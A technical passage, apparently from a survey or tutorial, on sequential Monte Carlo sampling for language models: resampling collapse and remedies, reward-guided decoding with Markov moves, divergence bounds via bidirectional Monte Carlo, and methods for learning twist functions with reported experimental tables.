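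The effective sample size does not detect collapse. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that when sixteen unrelated particles with equal weights go through one round of ordinary (multinomial) resampling, in which each place is filled by an independent draw, only 10.3 leave any descendants on average. The effective sample size is sixteen both before and after the round.

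Ahmadi and colleagues also counted lineages in real runs. They used diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in block by block, and weighted each particle by the model's confidence in its chosen tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, an average of 5.2 of the sixteen original particles still had descendants at the end of a run with LLaDA-1.5. With Dream-7B the average was 1.1, so in nearly every run all sixteen final particles descended from the same original particle.

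### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to resample less often. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) both resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which Ahmadi and colleagues set at half the number of particles. Between resamplings, each particle accumulates the product of its incremental weights. The estimate of Z remains unbiased if these products are averaged instead of the single-step weights. But the language model then keeps extending drafts that have little weight. The threshold also does not prevent collapse, since the low survival figures above come from runs that used it.

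Resampling can also be made less random. Systematic resampling lays the normalized weights end to end on a line of length one and places K evenly spaced markers on it, shifted by a single random offset. A particle that should receive 2.3 copies on average then receives either two or three, and if all the weights are equal, every particle survives. This takes almost no extra computation, but a particle with a tiny weight will probably still be dropped. In the GSM8K runs with LLaDA-1.5, systematic resampling raised the number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 6.2, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the sixteen stayed at 90.8%.

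Ahmadi and colleagues had more success with Chopthin, an earlier scheme that splits heavy particles, randomly removes some light ones, leaves the rest alone and keeps the remaining differences in weight. They combined it with a floor that raises every weight to at least 1/K of the largest. In the same runs, ten lineages survived and the share of problems with a correct answer among the sixteen rose to 94.2%. When a reward model chose one of the sixteen, accuracy rose in eleven of twelve comparisons, but in six of the twelve the confidence interval was consistent with no difference.

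Chopthin alone leaves the target unchanged, but adding the floor changes it. With nine A's and one B in the two-token example, a floor of 0.1 raises each A's weight from 0.01 to 0.1. The A's then have 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the total weight instead of 8.3%. This is the worst case for ten particles, and Ahmadi and colleagues report much smaller shifts in their runs. A floor makes sense when one distrusts the early scores, but the scores in this example are accurate, so it only adds error.

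A better proposal deals with the cause of uneven weights. Zhao and colleagues show that, for given intermediate targets, the weights at the next step vary least if the proposal draws each token in proportion to its base probability times ψ. The proposal needs a value of ψ for every token in the vocabulary, which is practical only if a network can compute them all at once. The improvement also depends on ψ. If ψ only indicates whether a permitted completion exists, this "optimal" proposal is the dead-end-avoiding sampler and still draws A nine times in ten. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) also describes the optimal proposal as only a partial cure for degeneracy.

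Tempering replaces one large change of distribution with several small ones. It samples complete texts from the targets p0 φ^τ, with τ rising from 0 to 1. At each stage the sampler reweights the texts for the small increase in τ and resamples. Sanz-Alonso suggests tempering as a way to satisfy the sample-size requirement without drawing more samples. If log φ has a normal distribution under the base model, the divergence between stages grows with the square of the increase in τ, so ten equal stages replace one divergence of 10 nats with ten of 0.1 nats each. However, reweighting and resampling never create new texts, so each stage also needs some way of revising the existing ones. Tempering doesn't help with a 0/1 constraint, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

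Some reasoning systems use a looser version of this idea, in which they flatten the weights during resampling. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that overconfident reward models make particle filters settle on one line of reasoning too early, and adjusts the resampling according to how diverse the particles are. Flattening moves the result away from σ unless the sampler corrects for it in the weights the particles carry forward.

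The remaining remedy is to revise the particles with Markov chain steps after resampling. Each step proposes a change to a particle and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leaves the current target distribution unchanged (a later section explains the rule). This lets copies of the same particle differ again. If the steps may redraw the whole text, they can also recover a beginning that no particle had. Suppose all ten particles in the two-token example drew A, and each gets two chances to replace its text with a fresh draw from the proposal. The rule always accepts a change from A to B here, so the chance that at least one B appears is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The method requires the model to write extra text and the reward model to score it, and the sampler then rejects much of that text.

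### Adding moves to reward-guided decoding

Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, tested this remedy on three open models with 7 billion parameters each. Their sampler extends sixteen particles in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science questions and 64 tokens for code. It draws tokens at a low temperature, which favours tokens to which the model already gives high probability. A particle's weight comes from a reward for its partial solution. For mathematics and science, a process reward model provides the reward by scoring the unfinished reasoning. For code, the reward comes mainly from running unit tests.

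When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, the sampler resamples the particles and applies two Markov-chain steps to each duplicate with a low reward. Each step rewrites the particle's latest block, then generates two continuations of the old version and two of the new to estimate how well each version is likely to turn out. The sampler uses these estimates when deciding whether to accept the rewrite.

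The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Best-of-N draws several answers and, in this comparison, keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, applied here to mathematics problems.

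| Model and benchmark | Base model | Best-of-N | SMC without moves | SMC with moves | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
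| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 34.3 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

The sampler with moves beats the one without by 2.6 to 15.3 points in all nine rows. GRPO is slightly ahead of it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, although Markovic-Voronov and colleagues claim that their sampler consistently outperforms GRPO. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B does marginally better with plain low-temperature sampling, which scores 43.0%.

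The fairest comparison is between the two SMC columns, since both samplers use the same rewards and number of particles. However, the simpler sampler has neither the moves nor the continuations, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The comparison with best-of-N on HumanEval is much less informative, because the particle samplers run unit tests during generation, while best-of-N selects using only the base model's probabilities. GRPO's code scores come from a model trained for mathematics.

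The moves also require generating more text. On 82 of the HumanEval tasks, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues increased the number of particles or samples from 2 to 128. Best-of-N and the sampler without moves both levelled off at about 73%. The sampler with moves kept improving and reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. So the extra computation helped, at least where tests could check the work in progress.

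These moves are a limited remedy for collapse because they rewrite only the latest block and cannot restore an early line of reasoning that resampling has removed. The sampler also lacks a single well-defined target distribution. Its particle weights are based on sharpening each of the base model's next-token distributions separately, while its acceptance rule is based on raising the probability of the whole text to a power. In addition, only particles with low rewards receive moves, which shifts probability towards high rewards without a matching flow in the other direction. The accuracy figures are therefore evidence that the method finds correct answers, but they do not measure how closely its outputs follow σ.

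## Measuring how close a sampler comes to its target

A high score is weak evidence that a sampler follows its target, as the sampler that only avoids dead ends showed. A program that always prints Ay would also satisfy the constraint every time, but it would miss nearly 92% of the target. Comparing the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average doesn't help here, because every permitted text earns the same reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which tests reward-tilted generators of images and text, warns that outputs can match the target's mean reward without having the right distribution.

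The KL divergence between the sampler's distribution q and the target σ, taken over whole texts, directly measures how far q is from σ. For many samplers, q(text) and p0(text) φ(text) are easy to compute for any text, but measuring the divergence also requires log Z, which has to be estimated.

### Two bounds on log Z

The importance weight w = p0 φ / q averages to Z over texts from q. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average of log w under q is at most log Z. The size of the gap follows from writing the weight as w = Z σ/q. Taking logarithms and averaging over texts from q gives

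average of log w under q = log Z − KL(q ‖ σ)

Averaging the same expression over texts from σ gives an upper bound:

average of log w under σ = log Z + KL(σ ‖ q)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels log Z and leaves the symmetrized divergence, KL(q ‖ σ) + KL(σ ‖ q). *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) introduced this method of bounding log Z from both sides.

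With the dead-end-avoiding sampler as the proposal, the calculation takes only two rows:

| Text | Weight | log w | Probability under q | Probability under σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ay | 0.01 | −4.61 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Bx or By | 1 | 0 | 10% | 91.7% |

The lower bound is 0.9 × (−4.61) = −4.14, and the upper bound is 0.083 × (−4.61) = −0.38. The true value is log 0.109 = −2.22, so the sampler's divergences are KL(q ‖ σ) = 1.93 nats and KL(σ ‖ q) = 1.84 nats.

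Such numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), a tilted model that generates molecules still has 51–56% of the untilted model's divergence from the exact target. In the two-token example, the base model's divergence is KL(σ ‖ p0) = 2.22. The sampler that avoids dead ends removes only about a sixth of this, although it eliminates every violation.

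### Planting an exact sample among the particles

These formulas require q(text), the probability that the sampler returns a given text. A particle sampler does not provide this probability, which is a sum over all the sets of particles that could have led to the text. Zhao and colleagues avoid this sum by treating an entire run, with all its tokens and resampling choices, as a single draw.

The lower bound comes from ordinary runs. Each run gives an unbiased estimate Ẑ, the product of the mean weights at each step, so by Jensen's inequality log Ẑ averages to at most log Z. The upper bound requires one exact sample from σ, which the algorithm plants among the particles:

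1. Choose one of the K places at random for the exact sample.
2. At each step, give that place the exact sample's next token and draw tokens for the other K − 1 places from the proposal. Compute all K weights as usual.
3. When resampling, copy the exact sample's beginning into a newly chosen random place. Fill the other places by ordinary resampling from all K particles, which may produce further copies of it.
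4. At the end, multiply the mean weights together to get Ẑ. Averaged over such runs, log Ẑ is at least log Z.

This follows from comparing the probabilities that a planted run and an ordinary run produce the same tokens and resampling choices. In the ratio of these probabilities, everything cancels except the factors for the line of particles that leads to the planted text. In the planted run, this line has probability σ(text) times a factor of 1/K for each step. In the ordinary run, each step contributes the proposal's probability for the token times the particle's share of the total weight. The proposal probabilities and incremental weights along the line multiply to p0(text) φ(text), so the planted run's probability divided by the ordinary run's is Ẑ/Z, just as w/Z = σ/q for a single text. The gap below log Z is therefore the divergence of ordinary runs from planted runs, and the gap above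 it is the divergence in the other direction.

The text a sampler returns is only one part of a run, and discarding the rest cannot increase a KL divergence. The lower gap is therefore at least KL(output ‖ σ), and the upper gap is at least KL(σ ‖ output). Together, the gaps make up the distance between the two bounds, so this distance is an upper limit on the symmetrized divergence, even when nobody can compute log Z or the output's distribution. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) showed this for an earlier family of samplers in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*.

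More particles tighten both bounds because they make the mean weight vary less, and that variation is the only source of bias in its logarithm. For a large number K of independent draws, the bias is roughly the variance of the weights divided by 2KZ². The planted sample also matters less, since it supplies only one of the K weights. The ten-particle sampler from the previous section, which returned Ay 39% of the time, has bounds of −2.85 and −1.82, so its symmetrized divergence is at most 1.03 nats. The true value is about 0.60. With a hundred particles, the bounds are −2.26 and −2.18.

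### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples for a 0/1 constraint. It also works for any potential φ with a known maximum, if one accepts each text with probability φ(text) divided by that maximum. Zhao and colleagues used it to collect 2,000 exact samples for each of two tasks, which took several hours for toxic stories and less than an hour for one-star product reviews. But exact samples are scarcest for the targets that most need an approximate sampler. When Zhao and colleagues made the toxicity target much sharper by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the inefficiency of rejection sampling led to constrained decoding.

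If the largest possible weight is unknown, one can choose a cap and accept texts as though no weight exceeded it. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) calls this quasi rejection sampling. A higher cap brings the samples closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate, and the method estimates both. The samples only approximate the target, because texts with weights above the cap appear too rarely.

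Another solution is to generate text first and then define the target from part of it. For infilling, Zhao and colleagues had the base model write 25 tokens, treated the last ten as the given ending and hid the first fifteen. The probability of generating both parts equals the probability of the ending times the target probability of the first part given that ending, so the hidden tokens are an exact sample from the target for that ending. This gives one exact sample per ending, and they repeated it for 2,000 endings. A later section describes a test that switches prompts to obtain a known target.

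The drawback is that the base model generated these endings. A user-supplied ending may be much less probable and harder to reach, so a sampler could pass the test and still fail in use. In their 2016 paper, Grosse and colleagues also propose a protocol for checking whether experiments on simulated data are relevant to real data.

### Noisy estimates and infinite divergences

The simplest estimate of KL(q ‖ σ) averages log(q/σ) over draws from q. In the two-token example, a draw contributes 2.39 if it is Ay and −2.22 otherwise, so a small sample can give a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose an estimator with the same average and a variance that is never higher. At each position in a sampled text, it uses the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions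 instead of the log ratio for the one token drawn. The target's next-token probabilities are out of reach, but the estimator can still supply KL(q ‖ p0), since

KL(q ‖ σ) = KL(q ‖ p0) − (average of log φ under q) + log Z

Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 texts for each direction of the KL divergence on the toxicity and review tasks, which gave 95% confidence intervals of mostly 0.05 to 0.10 nats. They used one estimate of log Z for all methods. An error in that estimate shifts every method's KL(q ‖ σ) by the same amount and every KL(σ ‖ q) by the opposite amount, so it changes neither the rankings nor the sum of the two divergences.

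*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) states that if Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, log Ẑ exceeds log Z by more than b nats with probability below e^−b. An estimate more than 3 nats too high therefore occurs less than 5% of the time. No similar limit applies to estimates that are too low, which are more dangerous because they make KL(q ‖ σ) look small. For example, in runs where all ten particles end up as Ay, the estimated divergence is zero.

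Hard constraints can make these measures infinite. KL(q ‖ σ) is infinite if q ever produces a forbidden text, and KL(σ ‖ q) is infinite if q never produces some permitted text, however unlikely that text is. If a run finds no permitted text, Ẑ is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding 10^−16 to the potential. When importance sampling from the base model found no sufficiently toxic story, their lower bound was about −36, close to the logarithm of 10^−16, so it depended on the constant they added and not on how rare such stories are.

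*PosteriorBench* (2026), which evaluates how well samplers produce texts with a chosen behaviour, separates the hit rate (the share of outputs that show the behaviour) from the divergences among the hits. It also caps the estimate of the forward divergence, KL(σ ‖ q). To estimate how likely the behaviour is under the base model, a sampler needs about

exp(forward divergence among the hits) / (hit rate)

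draws. In the two-token example, this gives about 9.2 draws for the base model, the same as for rejection sampling. The dead-end-avoiding sampler always hits, but its forward divergence of 1.84 means that it needs about 6.3. By this count, enforcing the rule at every step has gained very little.

### Healthy weights from a sampler that misses most of the target

Without exact samples, people often rely on the effective sample size, despite the blind spot described in the previous section. For the program that always prints Ay, the effective sample size is always at its maximum, because every draw has the same weight, 0.009.

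Xu (2026) proves in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* that a sampler has a high effective sample size whenever it reproduces the target perfectly within one region and never leaves it, no matter how little of the target that region contains. Xu works with continuous distributions, but the same argument applies to text. In one test, the target was a mixture of eight bell curves in 16 dimensions, and the sampler matched one of them. Its effective sample size was at least 97.9% of the number of draws, although it missed 87% of the target. Trained neural samplers that covered two of the eight curves reached 91–97% while missing 78–87% of the target.

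This failure can be detected with a reliable value of Z from another source. Xu shows that a sampler's own estimate averages to Z times the share of the target it covers. For the program that always prints Ay, that average is 0.009, while Z is 0.109. But comparing values of Z can't identify a sampler that covers every region in the wrong proportions. The dead-end-avoiding sampler's weights average to exactly 0.109, even though it produces Ay eleven times too often. The effective sample size is a better diagnostic here, since in a large sample it falls to about 12% of the number of draws.

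*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) concludes that the formula's derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations that the result can hardly be considered even a reasonable approximation of the quantity it is supposed to estimate. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes that quantity as more reasonable than the formula but intractable.

Even one exact sample from the target can be a stronger test. It has a 92% chance of being Bx or By, and its weight is then infinite because the program that prints only Ay can never produce either. Small omissions are harder to find, since a region with 1% of the target's probability has an even chance of not appearing in 69 exact samples. Xu also proves that evaluating the target at any finite number of chosen points cannot rule out a large region that the search has missed.

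### Comparing text samplers by divergence

Ranking samplers on the same target is easier than measuring any one sampler's divergence from it, because log Z is the same for all of them. Loula and colleagues compare algorithms by estimating the lower bound, log Z − KL(q ‖ σ). *AdapTrack* (2025) takes a similar approach to constrained decoding. If a sampler produces only permitted texts, its divergence from the base model exceeds its divergence from the target by −log Z. This difference is the same for every such sampler, so the comparison can use the base model's probabilities in place of the target's. *AdapTrack* estimates q from how often each output occurs in a batch of samples, which works only if outputs recur. If all the samples differ, they all have the same frequency, and the result no longer depends on how likely the sampler was to produce them.

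In *PosteriorBench*, samplers with lower divergences also gave more accurate estimates of a behaviour's probability. The error had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the capped forward divergence and 0.85 with the reverse one, KL(q ‖ σ). Samplers that needed more draws tended to underestimate this probability by more. Loula and colleagues found that correcting the weights improved both the approximation and accuracy most in text-to-SQL, where a model turns questions into database queries.

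However, a lower bound on log Z measures only KL(q ‖ σ), the mode-seeking direction. Ranking samplers by this bound would place a program that always prints Bx (divergence 0.78) above the dead-end-avoiding sampler (1.93). Zhao and colleagues therefore report both directions when they compare ways to learn twist functions.

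## Learned twist functions

In the two-token example, the particle sampler used the exact values of ψ(A) and ψ(B). For real texts, nobody can compute these values, but a neural network can learn to estimate them. Zhao and colleagues compared four ways to train such a network and measured how close each brought a sampler to its target.

### The optimal twist

The optimal twist of a partial text, ψ*, is its expected future potential:

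ψ*(text) = sum over completions of p0(completion | text) · φ(text + completion)

For a finished text, ψ* equals φ. Every completion of an unfinished text begins with some next token v. Grouping the completions by that token turns the long sum into a short one:

ψ*(text) = sum over v of p0(v | text) · ψ*(text + v)

In the two-token example, ψ*(A) = 0.01 and ψ*(B) = 1. One step further back, the empty text has the value 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which is Z.

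Under the target, the probability that a text starts with a given beginning is p0(beginning) · ψ*(beginning) / Z. Dividing this probability for the longer beginning by the one for the shorter gives the exact rule for the next token:

σ(v | text) = p0(v | text) · ψ*(text + v) / ψ*(text)

For the first token A, this is again 8.3%. The recursion ensures that the next-token probabilities sum to one. A sampler must draw from this distribution, because always taking the most likely token would produce B first every time and never Ay.

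A twist needs to be correct only up to a constant factor for each prefix length. If a network doubles ψ for all ten-token prefixes, their relative weights stay the same, and the extra factor cancels at the next step.

### Using the twist to choose tokens

The twist can guide the choice of tokens as well as the resampling. The best proposal for a given twist follows from the incremental weight,

w = [p0(v | text) / q(v | text)] × [ψ(text + v) / ψ(text)]

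Averaged over tokens from q, this weight is the same for every proposal that can draw all the necessary tokens, because q cancels. Its variance is therefore lowest when all tokens have the same weight, which requires q to be proportional to p0 · ψ. The result is the twist-induced proposal:

q(v | text) = p0(v | text) · ψ(text + v) / S

w = S / ψ(text)

where S is the sum of p0(u | text) · ψ(text + u) over all possible next tokens u. The weight no longer depends on which token the sampler draws. It equals 1 if the twist satisfies the recursion at that point, so any other value reveals an inconsistency between the twist's estimates before and after the token. (At the first step a perfect twist gives a weight of Z, because the sampler sets the empty text's twist to 1.) Zhao and colleagues note that this proposal is optimal only for resampling after every token. If the sampler waits several tokens,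 the best proposal requires a sum over all combinations of those tokens.

The twist network has one output per vocabulary token, like the language model, so S can be computed in a single pass. The true potential φ often can't score every token at once. If φ comes from a separate classifier, scoring every possible last token would take one call per token. Zhao and colleagues therefore learn an approximate twist ψ for the last position too, use it to draw the token, and run the classifier only on the finished texts. Multiplying each final weight by φ/ψ corrects for the approximation.

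The remaining computation depends on the network used for the twist. Adding one trainable linear layer to the frozen base model takes the least computation, but Zhao and colleagues found that this had too little capacity. A small three-layer network on top of the base model generally worked well and added little computation. A separate copy of the whole model, trained to output twists, roughly doubled the time of a forward pass and did not always do better. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that generation with a separate network takes two forward passes, one for the base probabilities and one for the twist.

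### What a wrong twist does

Because each ψ cancels, an inaccurate twist leaves the estimate of Z unbiased, as long as the twist is never zero where it should be positive. But its errors make the estimate vary.

Suppose a network correctly gives B a value of 1 but gives A a value of 0.1, ten times the correct value. The twist-induced proposal then draws A with probability 0.09/0.19, or 47%. A single particle estimates Z as 0.019 if it drew A and as 0.19 if it drew B. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to 0.109, but neither is close to it.

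If the network makes the opposite error and gives A a value of 0.001, the proposal draws A about once in 112 runs. The estimate is 1.009 in those runs and 0.1009 in all others. The average is again 0.109 and the variance is exactly the same as before, but this error is much harder to notice. Someone who ran the sampler twenty times would have an 84% chance of getting twenty identical estimates, with no sign that anything was missing.

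### Four ways to train a twist

The most direct estimate of ψ needs no training. At each partial text, the sampler draws M completions from the base model and averages their potentials. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes this as the usual approach for diffusion models of discrete data, such as text. The estimate approaches the exact value as M grows, but the computation grows in proportion to M. When success is rare, the estimate is unreliable for small M. With M = 8, all eight completions of A would be Ax 92% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. A trained network instead estimates ψ in one pass.

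**Regression on the outcome.** One can instead draw the completions in advance and train a network to predict their outcomes from the partial text. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict whether the finished text would have a desired attribute, such as formality. Their method needs only the base model's next-token scores and can combine predictors for several attributes. They reported gains in completing rhyming couplets, controlling topics and making translations more formal.

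This works because the prediction with the lowest average error is the share of completions that succeed, which is ψ*. However, the completions must come from the base model. If the dead-end-avoiding sampler generated them, every text that began with A would become Ay, and the network would learn ψ(A) = 1. Training is also harder when success is rare, because nearly all the examples are failures and provide little information about which beginnings are more likely to succeed.

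**Soft value consistency.** The second approach trains the network to satisfy the recursion. At each position, the loss penalizes the squared difference between log ψ(text) and log S, where S is the base-weighted sum of the next twists. Another penalty ties the last twist to φ, also on the log scale. Each update treats the next twists as fixed targets, as in the reinforcement learning method Q-learning. The training texts may come from any sampler, because the recursion has to hold for every text.

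For the potential exp(r/β), reinforcement learning researchers call β log ψ* a soft value. It differs from the expected reward. Suppose β = 1, one beginning always leads to a reward of 3, and another leads to 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected rewards are 3 and 2, but the optimal twists are about 20 and 28, so a sampler should favour the riskier beginning. A network that predicts expected reward would rank the two in the wrong order.

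The weakness of this approach is that it compares the network with a real outcome only at the last position. Information about success has to travel backwards one token at a time, through estimates that may be wrong. The logarithm is also undefined for texts with zero potential, so hard constraints need some adjustment.

**Density-ratio classification.** The optimal twist is also proportional to a ratio of probabilities, σ(beginning)/p0(beginning). In the two-token example, this ratio is 0.083/0.9 for A and 0.917/0.1 for B, so B's is a hundred times larger, which matches the optimal twists. *SIXO* (2022) estimates the ratio by training a classifier to tell beginnings drawn from the target from beginnings drawn from the base model. A well-trained classifier's odds give the ratio. The paper also describes using gradients to adjust the twist directly and tighten the sampler's bound on log Z,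 but random resampling makes these gradients too noisy for complex problems.

Base-model samples are easy to get, but target samples usually are not. The classifier also learns less from target samples that it already labels correctly with confidence, because each sample's influence on training is proportional to the probability the classifier gives the wrong label. *NAS-X* (2023) reports fast and stable training with this method, but the test used a simple statistical model of a changing hidden state, where the optimal twist had a known formula.

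**Contrastive twist learning.** Zhao and colleagues introduced the fourth approach. A twist defines an intermediate target πt, proportional to p0 · ψ, for beginnings of each length t. Contrastive twist learning minimizes

sum over t of KL(σ(x1 … xt) ‖ πt(x1 … xt))

This loss grows without limit as ψ(A) falls towards zero, whereas the divergence in the opposite direction would never exceed 0.09. The loss therefore discourages twists that make a sampler discard beginnings it should keep.

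To reduce the loss, each update raises log ψ on beginnings from σ (positive samples) and lowers it on beginnings from πt (negative samples). If ψ starts at 1 everywhere, A makes up 8.3% of the positive samples and 90% of the negative ones, so training lowers ψ(A) and raises ψ(B). The increases and decreases balance once ψ(B) is a hundred times ψ(A).

The method usually has to approximate both kinds of sample. For negative samples, it draws texts from a proposal and weights them according to the current twist. For positive samples, it can use exact target samples if rejection sampling or simulated endings supply them. Otherwise it runs the particle sampler with the current twist, scores the complete texts with the true potential φ, and uses their weighted beginnings. Scoring with φ keeps the network from being trained only on its own estimates.

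The approximation fails if no sampled text has a positive potential, because all the positive weights are then zero. In the two-token example, this happens in 32% of batches of ten base-model texts. Zhao and colleagues had this problem with their hard toxicity threshold, where training received no signal until the sampler happened to draw a story that met it.

### Experiments on small models

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on two models that were small even then. TinyStories has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories, and GPT-2 Medium has a few hundred million parameters. Every run used a single graphics processor and took at most nine hours.

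The first experiment used the 99% toxicity threshold on ten-token story openings, with a twist trained by the contrastive method for 5,000 updates of 1,000 particles each. It compared importance sampling with sequential Monte Carlo, using either the base model or the twist-induced proposal. With the base model as proposal, importance sampling generally failed, while resampling with the learned twist worked but needed many particles. The twist-induced proposal reached tight bounds on log Z with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, because the proposal already used the twist to choose tokens.

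The main comparison covered three tasks:

- Undesirable stories: TinyStories writes 20 tokens, and the potential is the classifier's probability that the text is toxic.
- Reviews: GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" with 10 tokens, and the potential is a classifier's probability that the review gives one star.
- Infilling: TinyStories writes 15 tokens that should lead to a given 10-token ending. One network learns the twists for all endings by taking the ending as a second input.

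Two baselines train a proposal directly, without a separate twist. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes KL(q ‖ σ), while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes KL(σ ‖ q). For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues had both baselines learn an adjustment to the base model's log probabilities, using the same kind of network as the twists. They trained each method on batches of 100 samples, with five random seeds.

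The table gives the divergence, in nats, between the target and the distribution of a single text drawn from each proposal without resampling. These figures depend on estimates of log Z made with 500 samples and the two-sided bounds described earlier.

| Training method | Stories, KL(q ‖ σ) | Stories, KL(σ ‖ q) | Reviews, KL(q ‖ σ) | Reviews, KL(σ ‖ q) | Infilling, KL(q ‖ σ) | Infilling, KL(σ ‖ q) |
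|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft value | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| Density ratio (SIXO) | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| Outcome regression (FUDGE) | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On the story task, PPO came closest in the direction it optimizes, and contrastive learning came closest in the other, only slightly ahead of DPG. On reviews, contrastive learning came closest in both directions. Outcome regression had the worst result in four of the six columns.

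DPG clearly performed best on infilling, where every method that could use exact target samples received them. Zhao and colleagues describe contrastive learning as comparable to density-ratio classification on this task, but contrastive learning's divergences are higher in both directions by more than the confidence intervals can explain. They suggest that the difference comes from the negative samples, which density-ratio classification draws exactly from the base model and contrastive learning has to approximate.

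The exp(KL) rule roughly converts these divergences into numbers of samples. The contrastive proposal needs about three samples on the story task and about 7,000 on infilling with a typical ending, where DPG needs about 130. So a learned twist could guide sampling poorly over just fifteen tokens when the ending was specific. In a much easier version with two missing tokens and a one-token ending, contrastive learning had divergences of 0.47 and 0.25. PPO's were 0.52 and 1.09, which suggests that it gave too little probability to some of the fillings that the target allows.

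Zhao and colleagues also measured how much exact samples help by training several methods on exact samples and, separately, on the same number of approximate ones. On the story task, exact samples reduced DPG's KL(σ ‖ q) from 2.48 to 1.50 and contrastive learning's from 3.22 to 2.68. On the review task, they did not help contrastive learning. Rejection sampling was so slow that this comparison stopped after fewer updates than the main one. At that point, contrastive learning was doing worse than both DPG and density-ratio classification on the story task, even with approximate samples. Its lead over density-ratio classification in the table therefore depends on how long training lasts. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when they are not, but with approximate samples the two performed almost equally on the story task in the main comparison.

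Exact samples are not available for sharper targets, so the only evidence is example outputs. With the review classifier's probability raised to the hundredth power and 500 particles, the sampler produced recognizable reviews for each rating from one to five stars. With the toxicity classifier's probability raised to the tenth power, it wrote a coherent story that the classifier rated about 88% likely to be toxic. The story was mild, and its score probably came from a few negative words. A better twist cannot correct this kind of classifier error, because it makes the sampler follow the classifier more closely.

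### Later work

Other training methods have since incorporated twists of this kind. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* uses a learned proposal to find a model's bad outputs, which ordinary sampling would seldom produce, so that training can make them less likely. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combines contrastive twist learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

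*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* extends the contrastive approach to diffusion models. It trains a network to predict the optimal twist in one pass, which avoids drawing M completions at every step. This saves the most computation when the reward itself is slow to compute.

Learned twists are not yet routine in sampling from language models. *When are likely answers right?* (2026), a study of how a text's probability relates to its correctness, estimates the value of partial answers from sampled continuations and leaves learned twists to future work. It also suggests adding verifiers or reward models, which, for step-by-step reasoning, can replace a twist trained from scratch.

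## Particle filtering with step-by-step reward models

Developers who want a language model to reason better often already have a process reward model, a network that takes a problem and a partial solution and scores either the latest step or the solution so far. Some of these models are trained on individual steps that people marked as right or wrong. Others are trained on labels made by having a language model finish the same partial solution several times and computing the share of correct answers. The process reward model's score can replace the twist function in a particle filter.

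### From reasoning steps to particles

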